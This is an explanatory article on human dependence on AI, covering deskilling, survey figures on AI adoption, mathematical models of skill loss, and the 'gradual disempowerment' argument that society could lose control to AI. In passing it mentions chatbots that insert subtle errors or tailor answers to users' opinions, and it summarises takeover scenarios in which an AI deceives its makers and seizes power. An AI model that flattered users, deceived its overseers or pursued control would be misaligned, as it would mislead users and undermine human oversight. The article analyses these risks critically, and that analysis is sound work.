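# Human dependence on artificial intelligence, and forecasts of how far AI and robots will take over

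## What dependence on AI is, and how much of it there is today

A person, firm or government depends on artificial intelligence (AI) when they can no longer do some task acceptably without an AI system. The subject became more important after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes, explains, translates and programs on request. People now use AI to draft letters and study mathematics, doctors use it to read scans, and companies use it to answer customers and write software. Psychologists, economists and medical researchers study how this affects people's skills and judgement. Forecasters try to estimate how much further it will go, and some describe a world in which AI and robots do most of the work. Much of the disagreement about dependence comes from imprecise language. Using AI a lot, needing it and being ruled by it are different conditions, but writers often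 present evidence for one as evidence for another.

### The terms

*Reliance* is the use of an AI system for a task or decision, whether or not the user could do without it. A man who asks a chatbot to polish his cover letter relies on it. Reliance becomes *dependence* when the user can no longer do the task acceptably without the system. A small shop depends on an automated bookkeeping service at tax time if its bookkeeper has retired and its accounts exist only in that service. Frequency of use does not determine whether someone is dependent. The shop may need its service only once a year, while the letter writer may use his chatbot every day and write only slightly less polished letters without it.

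*Delegation* means handing a whole task or decision to an AI system instead of doing it with the system's help. For example, a traveller delegates when she tells the system to choose and book a hotel, but not when she asks it for a few options and picks one herself.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. For example, a driver who once knew her city may be unable to cross it unaided after ten years of following a satellite navigation device. Her son learned to drive with the device on and never learned the streets, which is a *failure to acquire skill*. She would be relearning the streets, while he would be learning them for the first time. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The driver would show it if she followed the device's directions into a road despite a sign marking it closed.

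Two further terms apply to whole societies. *Gradual disempowerment* is a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. *Dominance of AI and robots* is a state in which machines do most work and make most consequential decisions, whether or not anyone meant them to rule. A small-scale example is a warehouse where robots fetch and pack the goods and software sets the prices and the staff rota, while a few people clear jams. The warehouse reached this state through its owners' choices, without any machine rebelling.

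### Losing a skill and losing autonomy

*Autonomy* is a person's ability to form beliefs, judge by their own values and act on those judgements. A patient exercises autonomy when she hears her options, weighs them against her values and chooses an operation, even though she could not perform it herself.

A person can lose a skill and keep their autonomy. A sailor who uses GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still decides where to go, and probably gets there more reliably than he would by the stars. The reverse also happens. An experienced caseworker may still know how to assess a benefits claim, at least for now, but have less autonomy at work because her employer requires her to follow a computer's score.

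Losing a skill can also mean losing autonomy, if autonomy depends on that skill. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 30 governments and international bodies helped to guide, divides autonomy into authenticity, which concerns whether a person's beliefs and values are really their own, and agency, which concerns whether they can act on their choices. Competence, meaning understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both. On this account, people can forget how to navigate by the stars and remain autonomous, but they need to be able to weigh evidence. Someone who lets a chatbot settle every contested question, and adopts whatever it concludes, gives up practice in weighing evidence, which would help her notice a bad answer.

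Bengio and colleagues use the term *cognitive offloading* for passing mental work to an outside system or to other people. It can free attention, but some research suggests that it also weakens the skill used in that work. They add that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people working with AI, and few practical ways to assess it. Skills are much easier to test, but a study that finds a drop in skill needs a further argument to count as evidence about autonomy, and that argument will depend on the skill.

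### Three tests of whether people could stop

Almost everyone has the right to stop using an AI system. *Practical reversibility* is more demanding, because it means people could stop without consequences they would find unacceptable. It depends on three things, which an accountancy firm that prepares tax returns with AI can illustrate.

The *skill test* is whether people can still do the task. If the firm's senior staff prepared tax returns by hand for twenty years, they could do it again after a few rough weeks. But if they have retired and their successors have only ever approved the software's drafts, the firm would have to train accountants from scratch, with nobody on staff to teach them.

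The *fallback test* is whether the organisation still has a workable alternative, in staff, records and equipment. The accountants may remember how to do the work and still be unable to do it, because there are now five of them instead of twenty, or because only the software can read the clients' files. Employers can check for dependence before a breakdown. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals that organisations test their employees from time to time, or hold "reliance drills", to see whether staff rely on AI too heavily.

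The *rivalry test* is whether anyone can stop using AI while rivals carry on. Suppose the firm has the skill and the staff to work without AI, but a return takes three days by hand and its competitors deliver in an hour. Its clients will leave. Clients now expect faster work, so the firm has become dependent even though nobody in it has forgotten how to do the job. No single firm can stop alone, but the whole profession could stop together if a law or an agreement bound everyone. Governments face a version of this problem. Bengio and colleagues list, among the difficulties for policymakers, the growing pressure to adopt AI quickly, which leaves little time to evaluate its effects.

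Training can restore a lost skill, and spare staff and readable records can restore a fallback, but neither reduces the pressure from competitors. The failures also make each other worse, since competition gives the firm a reason to dismiss its spare staff, and once they are gone nobody practises the old method.

### Ordinary dependence, and when it becomes a worry

People can fail one of these tests without disaster. Almost everyone in a rich country fails them for electricity, and it would not be sensible to practise living without it. Hospitals instead buy generators to cover the hours or days when they are likely to need them. Writing is an older case. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who objected that writing would make people forgetful. The king had a point, since few people now memorise long poems, but literate societies accepted that loss because they got libraries,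 contracts and science in return.

Many disabled people depend on a device for their autonomy. A blind lawyer who uses a screen reader cannot do her job without it, and taking it away to make her more independent would be absurd. If a system reads scans more accurately than a doctor working alone, a doctor who refuses to use it stays independent but gives his patients worse care. Bengio and colleagues report that chatbots designed by specialists to help manage depression already bring small to moderate improvements, and that their availability at any hour is particularly beneficial.

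Unlike electricity, which powers whatever its user has decided to do, an AI system that recommends whom to hire or what to believe about a vaccine takes part in the decision. Its mistakes are also harder to notice than a power cut. Bengio and colleagues describe chatbots that insert subtle errors into their text or produce answers to match the user's stated opinions. Catching these errors takes skills that the user may have stopped practising.

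Dependence on AI becomes a reason for worry when people lose the ability to check the system, when they delegate judgements about what matters along with the labour, or when a failure would be serious and they have no fallback. Depending on a supplier is also a risk, because the company can change its model, raise the price or withdraw the product. If a whole profession uses the same product, such a change affects all its members at once.

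People have worried about depending on machines since at least 1863, when Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that machines were evolving faster than people, and that people were becoming their servants by tending them. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was already impossible, the servitude had begun. This was an early statement of the problem of practical reversibility. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a people have destroyed most of their machines on the advice of a scholar, who concedes that humans without any tools or mechanical knowledge would die out within weeks. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) describes a society with no fallback. Its characters live underground in single rooms, where one vast Machine supplies air,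 food and conversation. Nobody understands the whole Machine any longer, and when it breaks down they have no other way to live.

### How much reliance there is

The available figures, such as counts of users, measure reliance on AI but not dependence on it. Measuring dependence would require taking the system away and seeing what people or firms could still do.

The best-known count of AI users is ChatGPT's. OpenAI told reporters at the start of December 2026 that it had passed 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 100 million in November 2023, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report. More than 100 million customers pay, including both individuals and business seats, or roughly one user in twelve. Google claims a billion monthly users for its Gemini app, and Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in the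 autumn of 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that monthly counts are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one. All of these are companies' counts of their own users. They measure reach, so a student who asks one question counts the same as a programmer who works with the system all day.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of U.S. businesses using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. The share has since risen to 24.6% for the two weeks to October 4 and 25.0% for the two weeks to November 1, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the same survey's data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Use varies widely with firm size. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) averages six successive rounds up to October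 4 and finds that about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23% of those with one to four.

The wording of the question matters at least as much. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services"; since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". Much of the apparent jump at that date therefore comes from the new question. (Since October 19, 2026 the form has said "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, which so far seems to have made little difference to the answers.) Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, points out that a business that needs AI to make what its customers pay for and one that has only automated its customer service both "use" AI. The old question came closer to identifying the businesses that need it, and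 under that question the share was only about 10% in September 2025.

Other surveys give far higher numbers because they measure different things. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three surveys for late 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some form of AI. Allen attributes much of the gap to firm size, since most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. But firm size can explain only part of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by their number of employees, which raises the Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. The rest of the gap is presumably due to differences in who answers the surveys and what they think counts as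 use.

AI use looks more modest when measured by working time. Allen reports that 12% of workers used generative AI every day in the week before the November 2025 survey, against 35% who used it at least once. The closest figure for hours comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, a little under 4% of a forty-hour week. This figure covers only the executives' own use, so it can't be taken as the share of all work hours that AI assists. Hours are also a poor measure of delegation, because a person may spend only two minutes handing over a whole task.

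In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten of the executives reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Those firms would probably have lost little by dropping AI, at least at the time of the survey. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 former participants in its American small-business programme and found that 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These businesses are hardly typical of small businesses, and even those that had fully integrated AI may have kept a fallback.

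Reliance on AI seems to be deepest in software. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI counted more than 2 million weekly users of Codex, its programming tool. AI companies also publish estimates, based on their own methods of counting, of how much of their code their models write. These estimates don't measure dependence, because the share could be just as high at a company whose engineers could take over again tomorrow as at one whose engineers no longer understood the code and so depended on the models.

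## Mathematical models of how reliance and skill affect each other

Reliance on AI could turn into dependence through a feedback loop. When an AI system does a task better than a person, she hands over more of that work. She then practises less and gets worse at the task, which gives her a reason to hand over still more. The loop can also run the other way. Someone who is better than the system has little reason to use it, so she keeps practising and stays better. Two translators who start with nearly the same ability could therefore end up with very different levels of skill.

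Several researchers have written equations for this loop between reliance and skill. The equations show what would follow if the loop works as described, including how small an initial difference could matter. Experiments are needed to test whether it does work that way.

### A model with two possible endings

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow one learner through a long series of similar tasks. They track two numbers, each between 0 and 1. Skill, θ (theta), is how well the learner does the tasks unaided, with 1 meaning perfectly. Reliance, p, is the share of tasks she hands to an AI system. The two change together:

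θ′ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

p′ = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here θ′ and p′ are the rates at which skill and reliance change, with positive values for increases and negative values for decreases.

In the first equation, the term (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning. It grows with the share of tasks the learner does herself and with how far her skill is from perfect, since someone who makes more mistakes has more to correct. The term Δpθ represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks she hands over and with the skill she has to lose. Δ (delta) sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near either end.

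The second equation compares the learner's loss on a task with the AI's. Huang and Vishnoi define loss as the squared distance from a perfect result, so the learner's loss is (1 − θ)² and the AI's is (1 − θₐ)², where θₐ is the AI's skill. Reliance rises when the learner's loss is larger than the AI's and falls when it is smaller. κ (kappa) sets how quickly she reacts, and p(1 − p) keeps reliance between 0 and 1. The learner considers only who does the task better now, not how handing it over will affect her skill.

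Suppose first that her reliance never changes, perhaps because her employer sends a fixed 30% of the tasks to the AI. Her skill then settles where learning and forgetting balance, at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ = 2 and p = 0.3, that is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54, compared with 1 without AI. She reaches the same level whether she starts as a beginner or an expert, so there is no tipping point.

Once reliance can change, there are two stable end states. In one, the learner has full skill and never uses AI (θ = 1, p = 0). In the other, she has no skill and hands over everything (θ = 0, p = 1). There is also a *saddle point* between them, where skill and reliance stay constant if undisturbed, but a small change can send the learner toward either end state. At the saddle point, she is exactly as skilled as the AI and her reliance is (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ).

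A boundary through the saddle separates the starting points that lead to full skill from those that lead to no skill. A learner ends with no skill if her initial reliance is above the boundary for her initial level of skill. The boundary rises with skill, so an expert can start with more reliance than a beginner and still end with full skill.

With Δ = 2, the saddle lies at p = 1/3 when the AI's skill is 0.5 and at p = 1/9 when it is 0.8. A learner with a skill of 0.5 can therefore hand almost a third of her tasks to the weaker system and still end with full skill. With the stronger system, her limit is no higher than a ninth, because that is the limit even for someone with a skill of 0.8. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill never raises this limit, so better AI makes it easier to end up with low skill.

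The table shows approximate solutions to the equations, calculated in steps of one time unit, with Δ = 2, κ = 3 and θₐ = 0.5. Three learners start with a skill of 0.4 and differ only in initial reliance. Steps this large make the approximation rough, because the equations describe continuous change.

| Time | Starts at p = 0.3: skill | Reliance | Starts at p = 0.2: skill | Reliance | No AI: skill |
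|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.443 | 0.369 | 0.477 | 0.253 | 0.544 |
| 2 | 0.449 | 0.411 | 0.514 | 0.266 | 0.657 |
| 3 | 0.438 | 0.450 | 0.535 | 0.258 | 0.734 |
| 4 | 0.417 | 0.499 | 0.552 | 0.239 | 0.786 |

The learner who starts with a reliance of 0.3 improves at first, because she does most of the tasks herself and learns faster than she forgets. But the AI is still better than she is, so her reliance keeps rising. By the third step she is forgetting faster than she learns, and she eventually loses all her skill. The learner who starts with a reliance of 0.2 overtakes the AI at the second step and then begins to do more of the tasks herself. For a skill of 0.4, the boundary between these two outcomes is a reliance of roughly 0.24.

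The first learner's early results are misleading, because the AI helps her at first but she soon does worse than she would have alone. At the start, her average loss is 0.327 with the AI, compared with 0.36 without it. One step later, her loss is 0.288 with the AI, but it would have been 0.208 without it. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts out worse than the AI would eventually do better working without it. This holds even for a learner who reaches full skill while using the AI, because she takes longer to get there.

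That result depends on the model's assumption that everyone who practises long enough becomes perfect, while the AI never does. This is hard to accept for most real skills, because most people level off well before perfection. Someone who could never get beyond 0.6 alone would always produce better work with a system at 0.8, even as her own skill declined. How much that decline matters depends on whether she needs the skill for something else, such as noticing the system's mistakes.

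### How far the model survives changes

Huang and Vishnoi still found two outcomes when they changed several of their assumptions, though they tested some of the variants only by simulation. If the learner overestimates the AI, more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome. If she studies the AI's answers, her skill in that outcome falls to βθₐ/(β + Δ) instead of zero, where β is how strongly she learns from the answers. When β equals Δ, her skill falls to half the AI's.

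The pull towards delegation also depends on the task. An AI system can solve a routine homework problem with little help, but a research paper written with AI depends heavily on the user's ability to guide and revise it. In the model, the pull weakens as the AI's output depends more on the user's skill, and disappears if the output depends only on that skill. The loop should therefore be strongest for tasks that a novice can delegate entirely.

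Nobody has yet fitted this model to real learners, and Huang and Vishnoi illustrate the fitting procedure with invented data. They say evidence against the model would include finding that early reliance makes no difference to later skill among people who start equally skilled, or that a better AI system does not lower the level of reliance at which people tip over. Researchers would need to test people on randomly chosen tasks without AI, since the tasks people choose to do alone may be the ones they are best at.

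The low-skill state is also reversible in the model, because removing the AI sets p to zero and skill then always rises. With Δ = 2, a learner who delegates everything takes about 51 units of time to fall from a skill of 0.5 to 0.01, but only about 5.6 to recover when working unaided. She stays in the low-skill state because the AI remains available and every task she does herself while relearning turns out worse than if the AI had done it. The accountancy firm that cannot slow down while its competitors use AI is in a similar position.

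### A claimed threshold at 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a stronger claim. They argue that human capability collapses abruptly once AI is good enough, and that the loss is then practically irreversible. They are electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, and their model also has two equations:

H′ = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D′ = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

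H is human capability, D is the share of tasks people delegate and K is the capability of the AI, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The first equation is again learning minus forgetting, where α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. The small constant ε, usually 0.01, lets someone with no capability start learning. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The last term, which the first model lacks, adds social pressure to delegate because others do. D̄ is the average delegation in the population and δ is the strength of the pressure. For any K below 1, the model again has two stable end states, full capability without delegation and full delegation without capability.

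The threshold comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 steps, with some randomness in how each person's capability and delegation change. Average capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. The fall was steepest near 0.85, so Park and colleagues call that the critical threshold. Varying the other settings moved the threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92.

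The equations contain no threshold at 0.85. Without randomness, full capability remains stable for every K below 1. In Park and colleagues' supplementary analysis, a population that starts with a capability of 0.95 and almost no delegation stays near full capability until K reaches 1. But the people in the main simulations start with a capability of about 0.8, so the collapse occurs roughly where the AI is slightly better than they are. A different starting capability would probably move the threshold. The simulations also depend on "scope", the share of tasks that AI can do, which does not appear in either equation. The researchers say that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model and that nobody has observed it.

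They also estimate K for real systems by dividing each system's score by that of human experts on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. The average ratio was 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.86 for GPT-4, both dated March 2023, and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. By these estimates, AI passed the threshold in 2023. Yet nine in ten executives in a survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on employment or productivity over three years, which is hard to reconcile with a society past that threshold.

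This does not quite refute the model, because a step in its simulations could be a week or a year. Test scores also overstate what AI can do at work, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, and a less favourable estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result lowers its average to 0.83, just below the threshold. But they want to use the threshold to govern AI. Regulators could hardly do that, because the model gives no dates for the threshold's effects, and the uncertainty about its position is larger than the distance they need to measure.

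### Practice days and AI failures

Park and colleagues also simulated whether compulsory practice could prevent the collapse. With K at 0.90 and no intervention, capability ended at 0.159. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI, or one day in a five-day week, raised it to 0.305, which they describe as preserving 92% more capability. But 0.305 is still less than a third of full capability and far below the starting level of 0.8. Capability passed 0.5, the level they treat as resilient, only when practice took up 40% of tasks, or two days a week.

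Occasional AI failures had a similar effect. At K = 0.90, capability ended at 0.127 with a perfectly reliable system and at 0.346, 2.7 times as high, when the AI was unavailable in 25% of the time steps. Park and colleagues conclude that perfect reliability leaves people most vulnerable in the long run. In their simulation, though, a failure only means that everyone works without AI for one step, so it serves as practice. The simulation leaves out the harm failures do, such as making patients wait while a hospital's system is down. A hospital could get the same benefit from a planned drill.

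One objection is that people who delegate one task have more time for others. Park and colleagues tested this by modelling people with two skills who spend all the time saved on the first practising the second. Total capability rose modestly, but only while the AI was good at the first task and poor at the second. Once it was good at both, both skills collapsed. This version of the model leaves out new tasks that people might take up as AI takes over old ones, so it cannot show that the benefit must be temporary.

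### The fit to real data

Park and colleagues say they calibrated the model in four domains: school mathematics, colonoscopy, navigation and aviation. For each, they took one reported decline and calculated the rate of forgetting, β, that would produce it. In colonoscopy, for example, a 21% fall over 12 weeks gives a β of 0.02 per week. A formula with one adjustable number will always match one observation, so the four fits are not evidence for the model. The researchers acknowledge this but still see some value in using the same equations for periods ranging from weeks to decades, although that shows only that the equations are flexible.

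A more serious test of the model uses the mathematics scores of 15 countries in PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The average score for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. With only three adjustable numbers, the model accounts for about 95% of the variation across 102 scores (R² = 0.946). Straight lines fitted to each country matched the scores more closely but needed 30 adjustable numbers, and the model did better on a standard measure that penalises extra ones.

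This test, however, uses internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. A pupil with a smartphone does not necessarily use it to do her mathematics, and nearly all the scores predate ChatGPT. Phones could also lower scores by distracting pupils, which might produce much the same curve. The high R² is weaker support for the model than it seems, because countries differ from one another far more than most of them changed over the period, so a model that gets each country's general level right will account for most of the variation.

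Park and colleagues fitted only the first equation, with internet adoption as an outside input. They did not use the second equation, in which lower capability leads to more delegation. The test scores are therefore no evidence for the feedback loop or the threshold, even if one accepts internet adoption as a measure of delegation. The researchers say that the data are consistent with their model but cannot establish a cause.

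### Whether lost skills come back

Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated a capability for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover it. This result follows largely from the factor (H + ε) in their first equation, which makes learning slower the less a person already knows. They justify the factor by pointing out that nobody can learn calculus without algebra. The factor is reasonable for some subjects, but including it means they assumed the near-irreversibility rather than discovered it.

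Even with that assumption, the model does not imply that recovery takes centuries. Park and colleagues estimate that going from zero to half of full capability takes about 2,000 units. That figure matches the initial speed of learning, but learning accelerates as capability grows. Solving their equation with their own settings gives about 92 units, and their analysis of recovery times elsewhere in the paper gives 28 to 78. A fall from 0.5 to 0.01 under full delegation takes about 130 units at their baseline forgetting speed, so recovery in this model is somewhat faster than loss.

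Relearning is usually quicker than learning for the first time. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported timing himself as he memorised lists of meaningless syllables and later relearned them. After a month, relearning still took about a fifth less time than the original learning. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick reported that people who had studied Spanish at school up to fifty years earlier had forgotten a good deal in the first few years, but much of what remained then lasted for decades. Park and colleagues cite both men to support setting ε at 0.25 for individuals, which gives the 28-unit recovery. They reserve the slow recovery for institutions that have lost a capability.

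Neither model accounts for this advantage. Each represents skill by a single number, so a lapsed expert at 0.1 and a beginner at 0.1 improve at the same speed. The models are therefore probably too pessimistic about deskilling, though the advantage does not help people who never acquired the skill. Remembering syllables and school Spanish also differs greatly from reading a scan or judging a legal argument, so these findings don't establish how fast professionals regain that kind of judgement.

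Two later models drop the assumption that learning requires existing skill and still produce two stable states. In both, people copy the working methods of others who are doing well. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) adds a force that works against the loop. AI-assisted work becomes less valuable as more people use AI, because their work becomes alike. If this loss of value is larger than the effect of skill loss, there is no tipping point. If it is smaller, a population can get stuck. In a simplified version of the model, where fully skilled unaided work is worth 1, most people switch to AI once AI's basic benefit reaches about 0.925, and go back to unaided work only when it falls to about 0.325.

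In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) examines what it would take for such a population to return to working without AI. Someone who gives up AI starts with almost no skill, so at first nobody has a reason to copy her. She has to become good enough to attract others before she goes back to AI. In one example, she succeeds only if AI-assisted work is worth less than 0.32, on a scale where expert work is worth 1. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49, so AI has to lose less of its value before they give it up.

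How fast people lose the skill does not affect that figure. In this model, good retraining would do more to make AI adoption reversible than slowing skill loss would. Lambiotte also finds that a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices, can leave a population relying on AI after the advantage ends.

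## The argument that society as a whole could lose control gradually

A society could lose control of its economy and government even if its people kept all their skills, because employers and officials might no longer need those skills. Models of how reliance erodes individual ability do not cover this possibility. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make the fullest case for it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that ordinary, incremental progress in AI could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which they consider an existential catastrophe because humanity would never recover its potential. Their case rests on history and economic reasoning, so its strength depends on whether each step holds.

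### Why institutions have served people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems partly by deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. The systems also need people to function, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people underrate it because every society so far has had it.

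A woman can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her labour. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and Kulveit and colleagues report that around 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century. States need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them.

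### Why competition would push people out

AI could take over these roles, including those of audience and customer. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change. A company whose managers review every decision will lose business to one that lets an AI system decide in seconds. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI worker requires only computing power. The law also requires employers to pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people, but imposes few equivalent costs for AI.

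Expectations alone can start the process. If students believe that AI will soon do most accountancy, fewer will train as accountants and firms will take on fewer trainees. The profession then needs AI sooner than it otherwise would. The early stages may look harmless because, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out, people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone.

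Governments face the same problem, on a larger scale, as the accountancy firm that cannot work by hand while its rivals use AI. A country that insists on human officers and officials may fall behind a rival that does not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard rules that require human oversight, or that restrict what AI systems may own, mostly as stopgaps. Companies gain more from getting round such rules when the rules cost them more money. If only some countries adopt the rules, people could have the least influence in the most powerful economies.

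Competition does not always lead companies to neglect safety, however. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) point out that drug companies race each other to market but rarely cut corners, because regulators refuse to approve untested drugs, courts can award heavy damages, and doctors prefer medicines with a track record. No company gains by skipping trials, so none has to fear that its rivals will. Grey and Segerie note that AI development has few such rules so far.

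Drugs are probably easier to regulate than AI. A dangerous drug has identifiable victims, while a company that replaces its managers with software may harm nobody in particular. A government can also keep an untested drug out of its pharmacies, but it cannot stop a rival state from automating its army.

### A state that no longer needs its workers' taxes

A made-up democracy can illustrate the step from economic change to political change. It raises 100 billion a year in taxes, 80 billion from wages and workers' spending and 20 billion from company profits. Its government would like to cancel an election that it expects to lose, but decides to hold it for two reasons. If a tenth of the workforce went on strike for a year in protest, the treasury would lose about 8 billion directly, and more as company profits fell. The government would also need police officers and soldiers to break up demonstrations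 attended by their own relatives.

Twenty years later AI systems do most of the work. Taxes on wages and workers' spending now bring in 15 billion, and taxes on AI-run firms bring in 85 billion. The same strike would cost the treasury only 1.5 billion, and the firms would keep running. AI systems watch for unrest and do much of the policing, so fewer officers could refuse an order. Most citizens now live on state payments that the government could cut. They have the same constitution and the same votes, but the government has much less to lose by ignoring them.

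Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a proposal for a "token tax" on AI, uses the same comparison to argue that governments should introduce such taxes early, while they still have reasons to look after citizens. It also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens while allowing them little political say. An AI-funded state might likewise keep its people comfortable and still disempower them.

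The historical evidence is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reported that growing reliance on oil and minerals had not generally made countries more autocratic over the long run, though other researchers dispute this. If oil's effect depends on the institutions a country already has, the effect of AI revenue probably would too.

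Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. They pay little tax on wages and receive a large share of public spending, yet politicians court them because they vote. If elections are fair, a government needs votes whether or not it needs labour. The example therefore works only if a government is willing and able to tamper with elections. One possible answer is that today's pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, and those workers expect to grow old. No democracy has yet had nearly all its citizens in the position of pensioners.

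### How one loss leads to others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI-run firms and shared out the money, people's income would depend on the state's goodwill just as the state needed them less. If people then rely on public opinion to restrain the state, they depend on a culture that AI systems increasingly produce. If the state regulates culture to protect them, it gains more control over what they hear about the state.

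Companies can also use their profits to shape laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades with smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and any law they won would bring them more money to spend on the next one. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes conversations in which people trust the state to fix the economy, democratic culture to fix the state, and perhaps an economic remedy to fix culture. He finds each answer reasonable by itself, but they all fail together if every system depends less on people.

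Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich or grow richer, while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The milder outcome might be hard to recognise, since the economy would grow quickly and public services might improve.

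### Why the loss might need no hostile AI and might be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could lose control even if no AI system seizes power or suddenly becomes much more capable. Many other accounts of AI risk involve a system that deceives its makers and takes over, often after a sudden jump in ability. In the gradual version, people lose control through ordinary choices, as managers use AI to cut costs, ministers try to keep up with other countries, and lonely people choose AI companions because they are always patient. Each system may do exactly what its user asked. Many small improvements in AI could have the same effect as one large one, since a company can replace its staff one department at a time.

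The loss of control could be permanent, the argument goes, because the usual ways of correcting it also depend on human participation. Strikes work because employers need workers, boycotts because companies need customers, and revolts partly because soldiers may refuse to fire. Past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they depended on human effort. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state run by AI could keep going without meeting those needs.

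The least secure part of the argument is the claim that the loss would be permanent, because handing over decisions is not enough to make it so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the goals and the rules, as shareholders do when they appoint a chief executive. By the definitions used here, machines could dominate work and decision-making in a society whose people could still overrule them. Kulveit and colleagues do not know at what point influence would become unrecoverable, and they list finding such thresholds as an open research question. They also believe that people can still intervene.

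### Accumulating harms and weakening abilities

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) gives a related account that ends differently, in a collapse from which society cannot recover. She contrasts a *decisive* catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an *accumulative* one, in which smaller harms build up and weaken society until some event triggers the collapse. The harms in her main scenario include manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. For example, false news reports and mass surveillance might leave people distrusting every official announcement. A cyberattack on the power grid that they would once have handled together could then cause a much wider breakdown.

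Kasirzadeh describes a society that becomes fragile and breaks, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe one that may run smoothly without serving people. Worsening responses to emergencies would therefore be a warning sign that supports her account, while efficient services that citizens have less and less say over would fit theirs better.

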